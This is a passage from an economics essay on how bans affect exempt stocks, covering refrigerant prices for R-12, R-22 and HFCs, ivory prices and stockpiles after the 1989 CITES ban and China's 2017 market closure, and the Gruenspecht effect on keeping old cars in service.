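years. The table applies this to a starting use of 27 million pounds a year and to Boroshok's low and high figures for the stockpile.

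| Yearly fall in use | 90 million pounds lasts | 150 million pounds lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 15% | 4.6 years | 11.9 years |
| 20% | 5.5 years | Never runs out |

This calculation is only an illustration. The stockpile included other CFCs, and the formula ignores recycling, smuggling, and the fact that some people would use less if the price were high. But the calculation shows why a shortage was so hard to forecast. With the larger stock, a small difference in how fast old cars disappeared could determine whether R-12 ran out at all.

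The supply outlook also differed from one CFC to another. In June 1998, Shapiro & Associates' *Options for the Management Surplus Ozone Depleting Substances in Canada* warned that Canadian car air conditioning could run short that summer, while other users would have leftover CFCs that someone would need to destroy. About 65% of American chillers still depended on CFCs at the start of 1999, according to ACHR News' *Compliance slow for CFC chillers*. Yet Powell (2000), in *Are there enough refrigerant supplies to go around?*, quotes an industry official who expected plenty of R-11, the CFC that most chillers used, and called R-12 "tight, not oversupplied".

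A chiller can hold more than a thousand pounds of refrigerant, which a technician can recover when the owner replaces the machine. Retiring a chiller therefore reduces demand and adds to the supply. A car brought in for repair has often leaked much of its refrigerant, so converting or scrapping it reduces demand but adds little R-12 to the supply.

### Conversion and scrapping

Conversion puts a ceiling on the price of R-12, but in 1996 that ceiling was high. Suppose a car will need *n* more refills of three pounds each. Conversion costs *K* dollars, and R-134a costs *Q* dollars a pound. An owner who thinks only about cost will keep using R-12 as long as its price is below

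*Q* + *K*/(3*n*)

In August 1996, R-134a cost about $27.50 a pound in Missouri, and converting a car cost from $450 to more than $1,100. If a car needed two more refills, even the cheapest conversion would have broken even only if R-12 cost $102.50 a pound. At the actual price of $35, the car would have needed 20 more refills to break even. Consistent with this, owners had converted only about 5,000 of the 90 million cars by the end of 1995.

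The ceiling on R-12's price later fell as R-134a became cheaper. Manufacturers had built too many R-134a plants, and in 2000 the official Powell quotes called R-134a's price the lowest buyers would see for 10 to 20 years. Conversion also made more sense when a compressor had failed, because the mechanic already had to open the system and replace parts. If conversion cost an extra $150 and R-134a cost $5 a pound, an owner expecting two refills wouldn't pay more than $30 a pound for R-12. That is within the range of R-12 prices in 2014 and 2019.

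Scrapping probably did more than conversion to hold down the price in the first few years. The last new cars with R-12 came out in the mid-1990s, and the official expected the vast majority of the remaining cars to be gone by 2002. Owners of old cars could also go without air conditioning, which was cheaper than using either refrigerant. In August 2004 an anonymous car-forum member, Duke2.6 (2004), wrote that people in the trade expected prices to keep falling because stockpiles were large and few owners wanted to spend money on an old car's air conditioning. This is weak evidence, but it fits the lack of any lasting price rise after 1996.

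### Forecasts and outcomes

Economists can use the price of a restricted chemical to estimate what the restriction costs. A company that can replace a pound of CFC for $2 will do so once the price per pound has risen by $2, while a company that would have to spend $10 will keep buying. The price rise therefore roughly equals the cost of avoiding one more pound, which is the marginal cost of the restriction.

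*Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) compares forecasts of the cost of replacing CFCs with actual market prices. Forecasts from May 1986, before the Montreal Protocol, were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12 and slightly too low for CFC-113, a cleaning solvent. Forecasts from August 1988, after the treaty, appear to have been too low. Smuggling makes the comparison harder for later years because illegal supply lowers the market price of CFCs without reducing the cost of replacing them.

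*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) found that official cost forecasts were too high for 12 of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules and too low for 6. This gives some support to the common assumption that such forecasts exaggerate what a rule will cost. The CFC forecasts were wrong in both directions within about two years.

Lieberman predicted that the phase-out would cost owners of vehicle air conditioners $28 billion to $42 billion over ten years. Lieberman assumed that 140 million vehicles would each need two more services, and each service would cost $100 to $150 more than before. Several of Lieberman's other predictions were correct. R-12 became much more expensive in 1996, few owners converted their cars at first, and the black market grew.

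Lieberman's total looks too high. If vehicles used 22 million pounds of R-12 a year and each pound cost $34 more than in the 1980s, owners paid about $750 million extra a year. Over ten years that would be $7.5 billion, about a quarter of Lieberman's lower figure, even if use had not declined. This estimate leaves out the higher labour costs that Lieberman counted, so it isn't conclusive. But Hammitt reported in a 2009 article that American compliance costs were close to the EPA's estimates, whereas Lieberman had criticised official estimates as too low.

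### R-22

R-22, the usual refrigerant in American home air conditioners, damages the ozone layer less than R-12 does, so governments phased it out more slowly. The United States banned it from newly made equipment in 2010 and ended its production and import on 1 January 2020. Owners could keep their old air conditioners and refill them from remaining or recycled stock.

In 1994, according to Lieberman, R-22 had recently doubled in price to $2 a pound. Powell's *R-22 Users Hit Hard in the Wallet* (2007) puts the price of a 30-pound cylinder at about $75 and warns that it might soon approach $125. Later prices come from weaker sources: a household advice blog (Home Tips for Women, *Freon pricing story not being told*) and a consumer guide (Mazzola, *What is a fair price for R-22 refrigerant?*).

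| Date | Wholesale price per pound | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | About $2 | Lieberman |
| April 2007 | About $2.50 | Powell |
| 2014 | $9–12 | Home Tips for Women |
| 2015 | About $13 | Home Tips for Women |
| 2016 | About $27, in Phoenix | Home Tips for Women |
| 2024–25 | $50–80 | Mazzola |

The price of R-22 rose about tenfold between 2007 and 2016, while companies could still legally make it. Part of the reason was that the government was cutting the amount they could produce. In the mid-2000s it allowed 65% of the 1999 level, with a cut to 35% due a few years later, according to ACHR News' *Counting the cost of supply and demand*. Buyers had also learned from the earlier R-12 ban. "We saw this with R-12," said a Kansas contractor quoted in *R-22* (2012), who was not surprised that the price had doubled or tripled within a year. The CFC tax didn't contribute to the rise, because R-22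 isn't on the list of taxed chemicals.

R-12's price levelled off soon after production ended, but R-22's seems to have kept rising, and one likely reason is that replacing it costs more. R-410A, which replaced R-22 in new home systems, works at a much higher pressure and would be unsafe in old equipment. Some other blends can replace R-22 after smaller changes, but many owners have to choose between an expensive refill and a new air conditioner costing thousands of dollars. Home systems also tend to last longer than cars did in the 1990s, and manufacturers were still selling new R-22 equipment in 2009.

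The EPA also planned further ahead for R-22 than it had for R-12. To help decide how much R-22 companies could produce, it commissioned ICF International's *Projected Servicing Needs in the U.S. Air-Conditioning and Refrigeration Sector* (2008), which estimated how much old equipment would need after 2010. With R-12, the government had relied partly on persuading DuPont to keep producing it for one more year.

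### HFCs

R-134a and R-410A are hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to reduce them under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Two industry groups that wanted the United States to join commissioned JMS Consulting and Inforum's *Consumer Cost Impacts of U.S. Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2018). It predicted that the average price of refrigerants would not change much after inflation if the country joined promptly.

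The forecast found "no reason to expect that refrigerant prices will behave differently" from how they did in the two earlier transitions. That is an odd reassurance, given the prices of R-12 and R-22. But the forecast was for the average price of all refrigerants, including the replacements, so a steep rise in the price of an old one wouldn't by itself prove it wrong.

The forecast also estimated that refrigerant makes up only 0.7% of the lifetime cost of a home air conditioner, while electricity makes up 66%. Even a large rise in the price of refrigerant would therefore matter little to most buyers of new equipment. As with magazines, this low share also means that a small shortage can raise the price a lot.

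The European Union cut its HFC quota by about a third in 2018, and the prices of common HFCs rose several-fold in the year or so before and around the cut. Prices then fell as users switched to other refrigerants, stockpilers sold, and smugglers brought in illegal supplies, much as they had with R-12.

In the United States, R-410A cost about $3.40 to $4.40 a pound in 2014, and contractors faced steep price increases in 2021 and 2022 as national limits approached and took effect. By 2025, makers of home air conditioners had switched many models to R-454B, which met a new rule and warms the climate less than R-410A. Contractors struggled to find enough R-454B that year, partly because suppliers were short of cylinders, and for a time it was harder to get than R-410A.

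American companies may still make or import HFCs, up to 60% of the baseline amount each year until the end of 2028. HFCs were therefore not yet a fixed exempt stock at the end of 2026, and new supply still affects their price. The limit is due to fall to 30% in 2029, when many air conditioners that use R-410A will still need refills.

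## When a ban also reduces demand: ivory

A ban can reduce demand for ivory by making it risky or shameful to own. People buy ivory mostly as jewellery, ornaments and name seals, which they can do without, whereas drivers kept buying R-12 because their air conditioners didn't work without it. If enough buyers lose interest, an exempt stock can fall in value even as the lawful supply shrinks.

### The 1989 decision

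Africa had about 1.34 million elephants in 1979 and 608,000 in 1989, and poaching for ivory caused most of the decline. In October 1989 the members of CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, voted to end international commercial trade in African elephant ivory. The ban took effect in most countries in early 1990.

CITES covers trade between countries, so each government decided what people could do with ivory already inside its borders. Hong Kong licensed dealers to sell stocks they had registered as pre-ban. Japan let owners register old tusks and sell them, and Americans could still sell ivory imported before the ban. *Status and trends of the ivory trade in Africa, 1989–1999* (Stiles and Martin, 2001) surveyed 15 African countries and found that domestic trade was mostly legal in all but Egypt, Gabon and Sudan. Cameroon required a certificate of origin for raw tusks, while Côte d'Ivoire banned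 the sale of tusks in 1997 but still allowed carvings to be sold.

Newly poached ivory is never legal, so the premium on old ivory cannot be measured against a compliant new product. The closest comparisons are illegal ivory and mammoth tusks, the latter being legal to trade in most countries because mammoths are extinct.

### Prices from 1989 to 2014

After the ban, tusks became cheaper in most places with price records. *The ivory trade and elephant conservation* (Stiles, 2004) gives prices for tusks of 5 to 10 kg in 2002 dollars. In China, prices fell from $261–464 a kilogram in 1989 to $120–170 in 2002, and in Cameroon from $86–107 to $29–53 by 1999. Hong Kong's price changed little, and Nigeria's rose.

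The African prices are weak evidence of lower demand. When exports stop, more tusks stay in the countries where elephants live, so the price there should fall even if foreign buyers want as much ivory as before. But if demand were unchanged, the price should rise in Asia, and it fell in China and Japan.

Governments also seized at least 191 tonnes of raw ivory between the start of the ban and June 2004. Stiles argues that demand must have dropped considerably if prices fell despite these losses. But the seizures show that smugglers were still moving a lot of ivory, so supply may have shrunk less than the ban's supporters hoped. Still, people in the trade said they had lost many Western customers. Campaigns in North America, Europe and Japan had made buying ivory shameful, and new import laws had made it risky to bring home.

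In April 1999, with the approval of CITES members, Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe auctioned ivory from government stores to Japanese dealers. They sold 49,735 kg for about $5.1 million, an average of $103 a kilogram. Only Japanese dealers could bid, and they couldn't re-export what they bought, so an open auction might have raised more.

At a second approved sale in 2008, about 102 tonnes of ivory sold for an average of $157 a kilogram, according to *Elephants and Mammoths* (Farah and Boyce, 2015). Chinese buyers could bid this time, but *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (Hsiang and Sekar, 2016) cites a report that they and the Japanese buyers kept prices low by agreeing to bid on different kinds of tusk.

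Small illegal tusks in China rose in price from about $750 a kilogram in 2011 to $2,100 in early 2014, according to a review of ivory stockpiles by ’t Sas-Rolfes et al. (2014). Chinese consumers had become richer, the government was promoting ivory carving as cultural heritage, and some people bought ivory as an investment, as they did jade and gold.

The 2014 figure may be too high for a typical tusk. Large tusks usually cost more per kilogram than small ones, but that year a licensed factory offered only $660 a kilogram for legal tusks averaging 36 kg, and a private dealer offered $1,100. Small pieces, however, sold online for $1,700 to $2,890.

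### China closes its market

In May 2015 China's forestry agency said it would eventually end the domestic ivory trade. Licensed factories had to close by 31 March 2017 and licensed shops by the end of that year, so dealers had more than two and a half years' notice.

The researchers Lucy Vigne and Esmond Martin collected wholesale prices in these years. Their *Decline in the Legal Ivory Trade in China* (2017) covers 2014 and 2015, and Save the Elephants' *Dramatic Changes in China's Ivory Trade* (2017) adds a later figure. The table shows their series next to the earlier prices.

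| Date | Ivory | Price per kilogram | In 2025 dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | China, 5–10 kg tusks | $197–350 | $510–910 | Stiles |
| April 1999 | African government auctions | $103 | $200 | Stiles and Martin |
| 2002 | China, 5–10 kg tusks | $120–170 | $215–305 | Stiles |
| Late 2008 | African government auctions | $157 | $235 | Farah and Boyce |
| 2011 | China, small illegal tusks | About $750 | $1,070 | ’t Sas-Rolfes et al. |
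| Early 2014 | China, small illegal tusks | $2,100 | $2,860 | Vigne and Martin |
| Late 2015 | China, small illegal tusks | $1,100 | $1,490 | Vigne and Martin |
| February 2017 | China, average wholesale | $730 | $960 | Save the Elephants |

By February 2017, the Chinese price, adjusted for inflation, was only slightly above the top of its 1989 range. Prices also halved in Vietnam, where many Chinese tourists bought ivory. Sellers in Hanoi quoted investigators posing as buyers an average of $1,322 a kilogram in 2015 and $660 in February 2017 (Larsson 2017, *China’s ivory ban sparks dramatic drop in prices across Asia*).

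Americans could still sell exempt rifles after the 1994 cutoff date, but licensed ivory dealers in China had to sell their stock before the end of 2017. In 2016 some shops cut their prices to clear it.

The coming ban probably wasn't the only cause of the fall in prices. Mammoth ivory stayed legal, yet its price fell 62%, from $1,900 a kilogram in early 2014 to $730 in early 2017, compared with a 65% fall for elephant ivory. China's economy was slowing, and a campaign against corruption had discouraged business people from giving officials expensive carvings, which would have reduced sales of both kinds. The ban may also have reduced demand for mammoth ivory by making all ivory seem suspect, so the comparison can't isolate the ban's effect.

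It is also hard to tell how much legal status added to the price. In 2011 legal tusks were about 40% cheaper than illegal ones. In late 2015 a legal tusk of 5 to 10 kg cost about $1,582 a kilogram and an illegal one $1,266, while many smaller tusks cost the same whether legal or illegal. A government committee decided how much legal ivory each workshop received and at what price, so these official prices don't show what carvers would have paid in an open market.

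The gap in shop prices was larger. In 2017 a pair of legal ivory chopsticks cost an average of $542 and an illegal pair $153, according to TRAFFIC's *New study finds China’s ivory market shrinking*. Part of the difference probably came from shop rent and workmanship, since licensed carvers worked by hand and illegal workshops often used machines.

Licensed shops appear to have obeyed the ban. National Geographic reports that the monitoring group TRAFFIC visited 71 of them in 2018 and found 17 closed and no ivory on the shelves of the rest. Other large markets closed or narrowed around the same time. The United States banned most sales across state lines in 2016, Hong Kong ended nearly all local sales at the end of 2021, and Britain and the European Union tightened their rules in 2022. Japan is the main exception and still has a legal market.

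Prices kept falling after the closures. Daily Maverick (2024) cites United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that African raw ivory sold for about $400 a kilogram between 2014 and 2018 and under $200 by 2023. Poaching and seizures had also declined, so demand seems to have fallen faster than supply. UNODC (2024) suggests this may be because investors had created a bubble, which burst when they learned that legal markets would close.

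### Did the price of ivory rise tenfold?

The best-known figure for ivory prices suggests that the 1989 ban made ivory much more expensive. The University of Bristol's *Increasing value of ivory poses major threat to elephant populations* reported that the global average price rose by about 1,019% between 1989 and 2014 and had slowly declined since. It called this a tenfold increase, although a 1,019% rise is slightly more than elevenfold.

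The figure comes from Sosnowski, Knowles and colleagues (2019), in *Global ivory market prices since the 1989 CITES ban*. They gathered prices from publications and from visits to markets in Africa, Europe and Asia. The prices cover raw tusks and polished or carved pieces, from both legal and illegal sales. Their equation predicts the price from the region, the type of ivory, the legality of the sale and an index of how much ivory people traded that year, and it explains 72.5% of the variation in price.

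Comparing similar tusks gives a smaller increase almost everywhere. In China the price rose from $197–350 in 1989 to $2,100 in early 2014, which is 6 to 11 times as high, or 3 to 6 times after inflation. In Cameroon, the price of large tusks was no higher in 2010 than in 1989, after inflation. Even the $400 that UNODC reports for Africa from 2014 is only five or six times the 1989 price of large tusks in Cameroon, before adjusting for inflation. The Bristol announcement doesn't mention inflation, which nearly doubled American consumer prices between 1989 and 2014.

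A change in the mix of sales can also raise the average price when no individual price has changed. Suppose raw ivory always costs $200 a kilogram and carved ivory $2,000. If a tenth of the recorded sales are carved in the first year, the average is $380. If half are carved in the last year, it is $1,100, almost three times as much. This is a real risk with ivory because most recorded prices are for ivory other than raw tusks. The largest collection, which TRAFFIC compiled for the World Bank, has 21,395 prices, and only 4,873 are for raw ivory.

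Sosnowski and colleagues' equation can correct for the mix of ivory if the price gaps between kinds of ivory stay the same over time. But those gaps changed a great deal. Asian prices rose relative to African ones, and in China the illegal price went from well above the legal price to equal to or below it within a few years. The abstract reports that the effects of type and legality differ by region but mentions no change in these effects over time. The high share of explained variation is weak evidence that the correction works, because an equation could achieve it largely by predicting that carved ivory in Asia costs more than a raw tusk in Africa. The data support a steep price rise in Asia up to 2014, but not a tenfold rise in the price of ivory in general.

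### Who held ivory, and why

Raw ivory is cheap to store and doesn't become obsolete, so its main carrying cost is interest, and dealers can wait decades for a better price. When the ban began, Hong Kong's dealers held roughly 670 tonnes. They still had over 100 tonnes 24 years later, according to ’t Sas-Rolfes et al., who suggest that selling small quantities at high prices was more profitable than selling everything at once. Dealers who still held ivory when Hong Kong ended local sales received no compensation.

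Carvers held ivory mainly so they could keep working. One Chinese workshop owner waited several years for an official allocation and bought 200 kg in September 2015, although the workshop used only 30 to 40 kg a year. Many carvers expected that year's allocation to be their last and planned to use it slowly.

Many private owners in Japan had pre-ban tusks that they had never meant to sell. *Ivory Towers*, an assessment of the Japanese market, reports that owners were increasingly disposing of them and registering about 10 tonnes a year for legal trade. Exempt goods that no dealer counted at the cutoff date can therefore supply the market for decades.

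Shopkeepers in Shanghai told customers that carvings would gain value, especially if the owner kept them in their plastic wrapping near a glass of water, which stops ivory from drying out and cracking. But licensed carvers told Vigne and Martin that collectors thought the ivory market was stagnant, and that people who had stockpiled jade had done much better.

The largest stocks may have belonged to criminals. ’t Sas-Rolfes et al. estimate that smugglers could have been sending an extra 150 to 200 tonnes of tusks a year to Asia, while China's legal factories had used less than 14 tonnes in total since their first allocation in 2009. Carving is slow and skilled carvers were scarce, so illegal workshops would have struggled to use so much ivory. The researchers therefore think speculators were storing much of it.

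They also note that low interest rates make storage cheaper and that seizures of raw ivory tended to rise when rates fell, with a correlation of −0.455. This is weak support, because with about 18 yearly observations the correlation just misses the usual standard for statistical significance, and both series could be following longer trends. In Vietnam, though, a trader told investigators in early 2016 that a few Chinese "big bosses" were holding ivory back to raise the price. Other traders wanted to get rid of theirs.

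### How old ivory gives cover to new

A smuggler can sell newly poached ivory as old, much as a seller could pass off a new magazine as one made before 1994. Hong Kong's licences recorded a dealer's stock mainly by weight, so a dealer could sell 10 kg of registered ivory without reporting it, replace it with 10 kg of smuggled ivory, and still pass an inspection. Conservation groups suspected this when the registered stock stopped shrinking in the early 2010s even though shops were still selling ivory to tourists.

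China's rules were stricter. Each legal carving over 50 grams came with an official card showing its photograph. But Vigne and Martin learned that buyers usually left the card in the shop, where a dishonest seller could reuse it for a similar piece. Some officials were so prominent that shops heard of their inspections in advance. In six cities, the researchers counted 1,060 pieces on open display in 141 unlicensed shops, 31% of all the ivory they saw. Sellers often kept more in drawers or had photos of it on their phones.

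Radiocarbon dating can identify recent ivory. Nuclear tests in the 1950s and early 1960s almost doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the air, and the level has fallen steadily since. Elephants take in this carbon from plants, so a laboratory can estimate when a tusk grew by comparing its level with the yearly record for the air.

Dating ivory works best on whole tusks. A tusk grows from its base, so dating the base shows when the elephant died, while the tip may be decades older. A pendant carved from the tip of an old elephant's tusk could seem to predate the ban even if a poacher killed the elephant last year. The test also damages the piece slightly and can cost more than a small carving is worth.

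Japan had long accepted a statement from a relative or acquaintance as evidence of a tusk's age. From July 2019 it required radiocarbon dating to register a whole tusk. This made it harder to add new ivory to the legal stock, but it didn't affect tusks that were already registered, or cut pieces, which didn't need registration.

### Can government stockpiles deter speculators?

In their 2000 paper *Elephants*, the economists Michael Kremer and Charles Morcom argued that expecting extinction can help cause it. Suppose ivory sells for $100 a kilogram, interest is 5%, and dealers expect a price of $500 in 20 years because elephants will have died out. That future price is worth $188 today, so dealers pay poachers to kill more elephants and then store the tusks, which makes extinction more likely. If dealers instead expect elephants to survive and the price to stay at $100, storing tusks loses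 money, so poachers kill fewer elephants and this expectation can prove correct too.

Kremer and Morcom proposed that governments keep their own ivory and threaten to sell it if elephants become scarce. If the sale would cap the future price at $200 a kilogram, a stored kilogram is worth only $75 today, and dealers have no reason to stockpile. The threat of official gold sales, described earlier, lowered the price of gold in a similar way.

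’t Sas-Rolfes et al. use this argument against destroying ivory. They say that destruction makes the remaining ivory scarcer and so rewards anyone who has hoarded it. They add that even thefts from a government store reduce the incentive to poach, because stolen tusks add to supply. Officials destroyed ivory to show criminals that they would not tolerate the trade. Governments had burned or crushed more than 65 tonnes by mid-2014, and Kenya burned about 105 tonnes more in 2016.

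The plan depends on dealers believing the threat to sell the stockpile. CITES members would have to approve any international sale, and past approvals took years of negotiation. If most members oppose sales, a dealer can reasonably ignore the stockpile, and destroying it changes little. Prices in China fell after 2014 despite the burnings. Demand was falling too, so this doesn't refute Kremer and Morcom, but it suggests that the destroyed ivory affected prices less than buyers' attitudes did.

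Evidence for the storage explanation is mixed. Farah and Boyce find that it fits the rise in legal prices but not the rise in elephant numbers or seizures. But elephant numbers rose only until about 2007, and most claims about speculation concern later years. In 2016 Thure Cerling and colleagues published radiocarbon dates for ivory from large seizures made between 2002 and 2014. Almost all of it came from elephants that had died less than about three years before the seizure. Few smugglers were therefore shipping tusks from old African hoards, though dealers could still have stored fresh tusks in Asia.

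### Did the 2008 sale increase poaching?

Supporters of the 2008 sale expected legal ivory to replace some illegal ivory. Hsiang and Sekar set out the usual reasoning in an equation. Let *L* be the amount sold legally, *s* the amount by which illegal supply rises when the price goes up by a dollar, and *d* the amount by which demand for illegal ivory falls. Illegal production should then drop by

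*L* × *s*/(*s* + *d*)

If *s* is twice *d*, a legal sale of 100 kg displaces about 67 kg of illegal ivory. The equation assumes the sale changes nothing else. But legal ivory can make smuggled ivory easier to disguise and buying ivory seem more respectable. If these effects are large enough, poaching rises.

To see which effect was stronger, Hsiang and Sekar used records from MIKE, a CITES programme that tracks elephant deaths at 79 sites in Africa and Asia. Field staff record what share of the carcasses they find are from illegally killed elephants. Hsiang and Sekar estimate that illegal ivory production jumped by about 66% when CITES announced the sale in July 2008, and that smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71%. They found no similar jump in natural elephant deaths, poaching of other species or Chinese purchases of other precious materials.

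The statistician Fiona Underwood repeated the analysis but gave more weight to sites with more carcasses. The jump disappeared, leaving a steady upward trend. *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, by Do, Levchenko and Ma, then reported that the jump occurred only at small sites, where a single judgement can change the result. If rangers find three carcasses, for example, deciding that two elephants died illegally instead of one doubles the recorded poaching rate. According to the paper, reclassifying seven of the nearly 1,000 carcasses found in 2008 would make the jump statistically insignificant.

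Sekar and Hsiang replied that errors in Do and colleagues' code had produced this finding, and that the jump appears at both large and small sites. Do and colleagues then responded. The scientists who advise CITES on its monitoring also rejected Hsiang and Sekar's claim in *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group*. Hsiang and Sekar replied formally in *Evidence should be used in global management of endangered species*.

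Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Counting every site equally shows what happened at a typical site, while weighting by carcasses shows what happened where rangers found the most dead elephants. Neither method directly measures how many elephants poachers killed, because some parks have more patrols than others and carcasses are harder to find in forests.

Do and colleagues also point out that raw ivory prices in Africa and China did not change markedly in 2008. This evidence is inconclusive, since easier smuggling would lower the illegal price and greater demand would raise it, and the two effects could cancel out.

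The sale could have affected elephants everywhere at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. It also coincided with the financial crisis and a collapse in interest rates. Hsiang and Sekar's explanation is plausible but unproven. None of these analyses found the drop in poaching that supporters of the sale had promised.

### Mammoth ivory as a substitute

Mammoth tusks come out of thawing ground in Siberia every summer. Russia's exports of them averaged about 17 tonnes a year in the 1990s and 60 tonnes a year from 2001 to 2013, and nearly all went to Hong Kong and China. In late 2015, good mammoth and elephant tusks of about 10 kg both cost $1,582 per kg in China.

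Farah and Boyce tried to estimate how much poaching the mammoth ivory trade prevented. Demand for ivory could affect both mammoth exports and elephant poaching, so they looked for changes in exports that had another cause. They used mining's share of the Russian economy, because miners often find tusks. They conclude that each extra tonne of mammoth exports reduced seizures of elephant ivory by up to 0.8 tonnes and that the trade lowered the price of elephant ivory by $80 to $120 a kilogram.

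Mammoth ivory exports averaged 84 tonnes a year from 2010 to 2012, and the authorities seized less than 12% of poached ivory. From these figures, Farah and Boyce calculate that each year mammoth ivory replaced more than 500 tonnes of elephant ivory and saved over 50,000 elephants. This looks far too high, because each kilogram of mammoth ivory would have replaced about six kilograms of elephant ivory. In Hsiang and Sekar's equation, a kilogram of legal supply can displace at most one. Seizures also depend on how hard customs officers look, so multiplying them by a fixed number is a poor way to estimate how many elephants were killed.

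Smugglers can also pass off elephant ivory as mammoth ivory. Farah and Boyce think this unlikely because the two are easy to tell apart. That is true of large carvings, where the grain is visible, but dealers told Vigne and Martin that nobody can tell which ivory a small pendant is made of by eye. Some dealers displayed mammoth ivory on the table and kept matching elephant ivory pieces in a drawer.

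### The seizures of 2026

C4ADS's *Holding the Line* (2026) reports the biggest ivory seizures in years, after a long decline. Stiles's *Is Ivory Trafficking on the Verge of Another Surge?* (2026) lists four large seizures between March and August: 550 kg in Zambia, 504 tusks in Tanzania, 1,193 kg inside hollow logs in Vietnam, and about 1.7 tonnes in Laos.

Experts disagree about whether this ivory leaked from old stockpiles or came from recent poaching in southern Africa. If it came from stockpiles, some holders may have given up waiting for prices to recover, and the seizures would be weak evidence of how many elephants poachers are killing now. Radiocarbon dating could show when the elephants died, and DNA could show where they lived, but Stiles reports that restrictions on DNA analysis are hampering investigators.

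## Old equipment kept in service longer: cars and power plants

Rules for cars and power plants usually set a stricter standard for new units and exempt those already in use, rather than banning production. Meeting the standard makes new units more expensive, so more buyers look for used ones, and the price of those rises too. An old unit can therefore become more valuable to keep in service even if buyers don't mind the standard itself and wouldn't pay a premium to avoid it.

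A higher price also gives owners more reason to repair old units, so fewer go out of service. The economist Howard Gruenspecht worked out this effect for American car emission standards in 1982, and it is now called the Gruenspecht effect.

### One car and one repair bill

Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, gives Gruenspecht's condition for scrapping a car that has broken down. The owner scraps it if

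value in working order − scrap value < cost of the repair

A 15-year-old American vehicle was worth $2,668 on average from 1999 to 2009, according to *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2015). Suppose the gearbox fails, a mechanic asks $2,500 to fix it, and a scrapyard offers $300 for the car as it is. The repair would add $2,368 to the car's sale price, which is less than the repair costs, so the owner scraps the car.

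Suppose a stricter standard for new cars raises the value of a working 15-year-old car by 10%, to $2,935. The repair would add $2,635 to the car's value, so it is worth paying for, and the car stays on the road. An owner who doesn't want the trouble of repairing the car can sell it to a mechanic or towing company, which can often do the work for less.

The delay matters because old cars usually pollute more than new ones. Gruenspecht used buyers' and owners' responses to prices, not pollution measurements, to estimate the effects of stricter standards for new cars that took effect in 1981. In these estimates, as Stavins reports them, the standards cut new car sales by 2% to 5% over five years. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell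 from the start. But by 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5% lower than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were 15% lower.

A rule can also fail if it makes new cars only slightly cleaner on average. In 1990 California required carmakers to include some zero-emission cars in their 1998 sales, but it later dropped the requirement. Gruenspecht estimated that carmakers would spread the cost over their other models and sell 2% to 3% fewer new cars. The extra pollution from old cars kept in service would have outweighed the reduction from the zero-emission cars.

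### How strongly scrapping responds to price

Jacobsen and van Benthem combined American registration records with monthly used-car valuations for 1999 to 2009. They counted a vehicle as scrapped when it disappeared from the register, so their count includes exported vehicles, about 5% of the total. Owners scrapped 1.6% of two-year-old vehicles in a year, compared with 14% of 19-year-old ones.

Comparing used-car prices with scrapping rates would give a misleading picture of how prices affect scrapping. If mechanics' wages rise, for example, owners scrap more cars, and the resulting shortage raises used-car prices, so high prices would seem to go with more scrapping. Jacobsen and van Benthem instead used changes in the price of gasoline, which affect what cars are worth but not what repairs cost. When gasoline rose by $1 a gallon, the most fuel-efficient quarter of used models gained $1,401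 in value relative to the least efficient quarter. Owners then scrapped fewer fuel-efficient cars and more of the less efficient ones.

From these shifts, Jacobsen and van Benthem estimate that a 1% rise in a car's value reduces the yearly scrap rate by about 0.7%. Owners normally scrap about 103 of every 1,000 cars that are 15 years old each year. They would scrap about 96 if those cars were worth 10% more. An exempt stock that responded the same way would last only slightly longer. In the earlier example of a million items with 10% attrition and 50,000 buyers who mind the rule, a 10% price rise would delay a shortage from 30 years to 32.

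But the effect is large enough to matter for fuel policy. Jacobsen and van Benthem used their estimate in a model of the American market to simulate tighter fuel-economy standards for new vehicles. In the model, 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings were lost by 2025 because owners kept old vehicles longer. Carmakers met the standards partly by selling fewer large vehicles that use a lot of fuel, so used vehicles of that type gained the most value. The share of savings lost varied considerably with the assumptions.

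| Assumption in the model | Expected fuel savings lost by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main case | 12.5% |
| Scrapping responds less to price (0.5% instead of about 0.7%) | 10.2% |
| Scrapping responds more to price (1% instead of about 0.7%) | 17.1% |
| Gasoline costs $3 a gallon instead of $1.83 | 21.4% |
| Buyers switch half as readily between newer and older vehicles | 6.6% |

Later research suggests the true loss may be smaller. Bento, Roth and Zuo, in *Vehicle Lifetime Trends and Scrappage Behavior in the U.S. Used Car Market*, used data from 1969 to 2014 and found that a 1% rise in a vehicle's value reduces scrapping by only 0.4%. In Jacobsen and van Benthem's model, that would probably put the loss a little under 10%. Bento and colleagues also found that the average life of a passenger car rose from 12.2 years in the 1970s to 15.6 years in the 2000s, which gives old cars more time to slow the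 effect of a new standard.

An extra old car also doesn't add a full car's worth of driving. A household that keeps its old car as a spare still has the same number of drivers. Forsythe, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Externalities of Policy-Induced Scrappage*, studied states that stopped requiring safety inspections. Owners no longer had to fix cars that failed or take them off the road, and the number of cars rose by about 5%. In an earlier version of the study, Forsythe and colleagues (2022) found that travel and fuel use had not risen in proportion, so calculations that assume they do greatly overstate the harm. Jacobsen and van Benthem's model may overstate it in the same way, because it gives each vehicle a fixed yearly mileage for its age and type.

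*Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2023) reports that new American cars emit over 99% less air pollution per mile than those sold in 1967, and that exhaust standards caused most of the decline. But older vehicles now account for most of the remaining emissions, and the standards give owners no reason to scrap them. The study's modelling supports higher registration fees for dirty vehicles, which would make keeping an old car more expensive.

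### Coal plants

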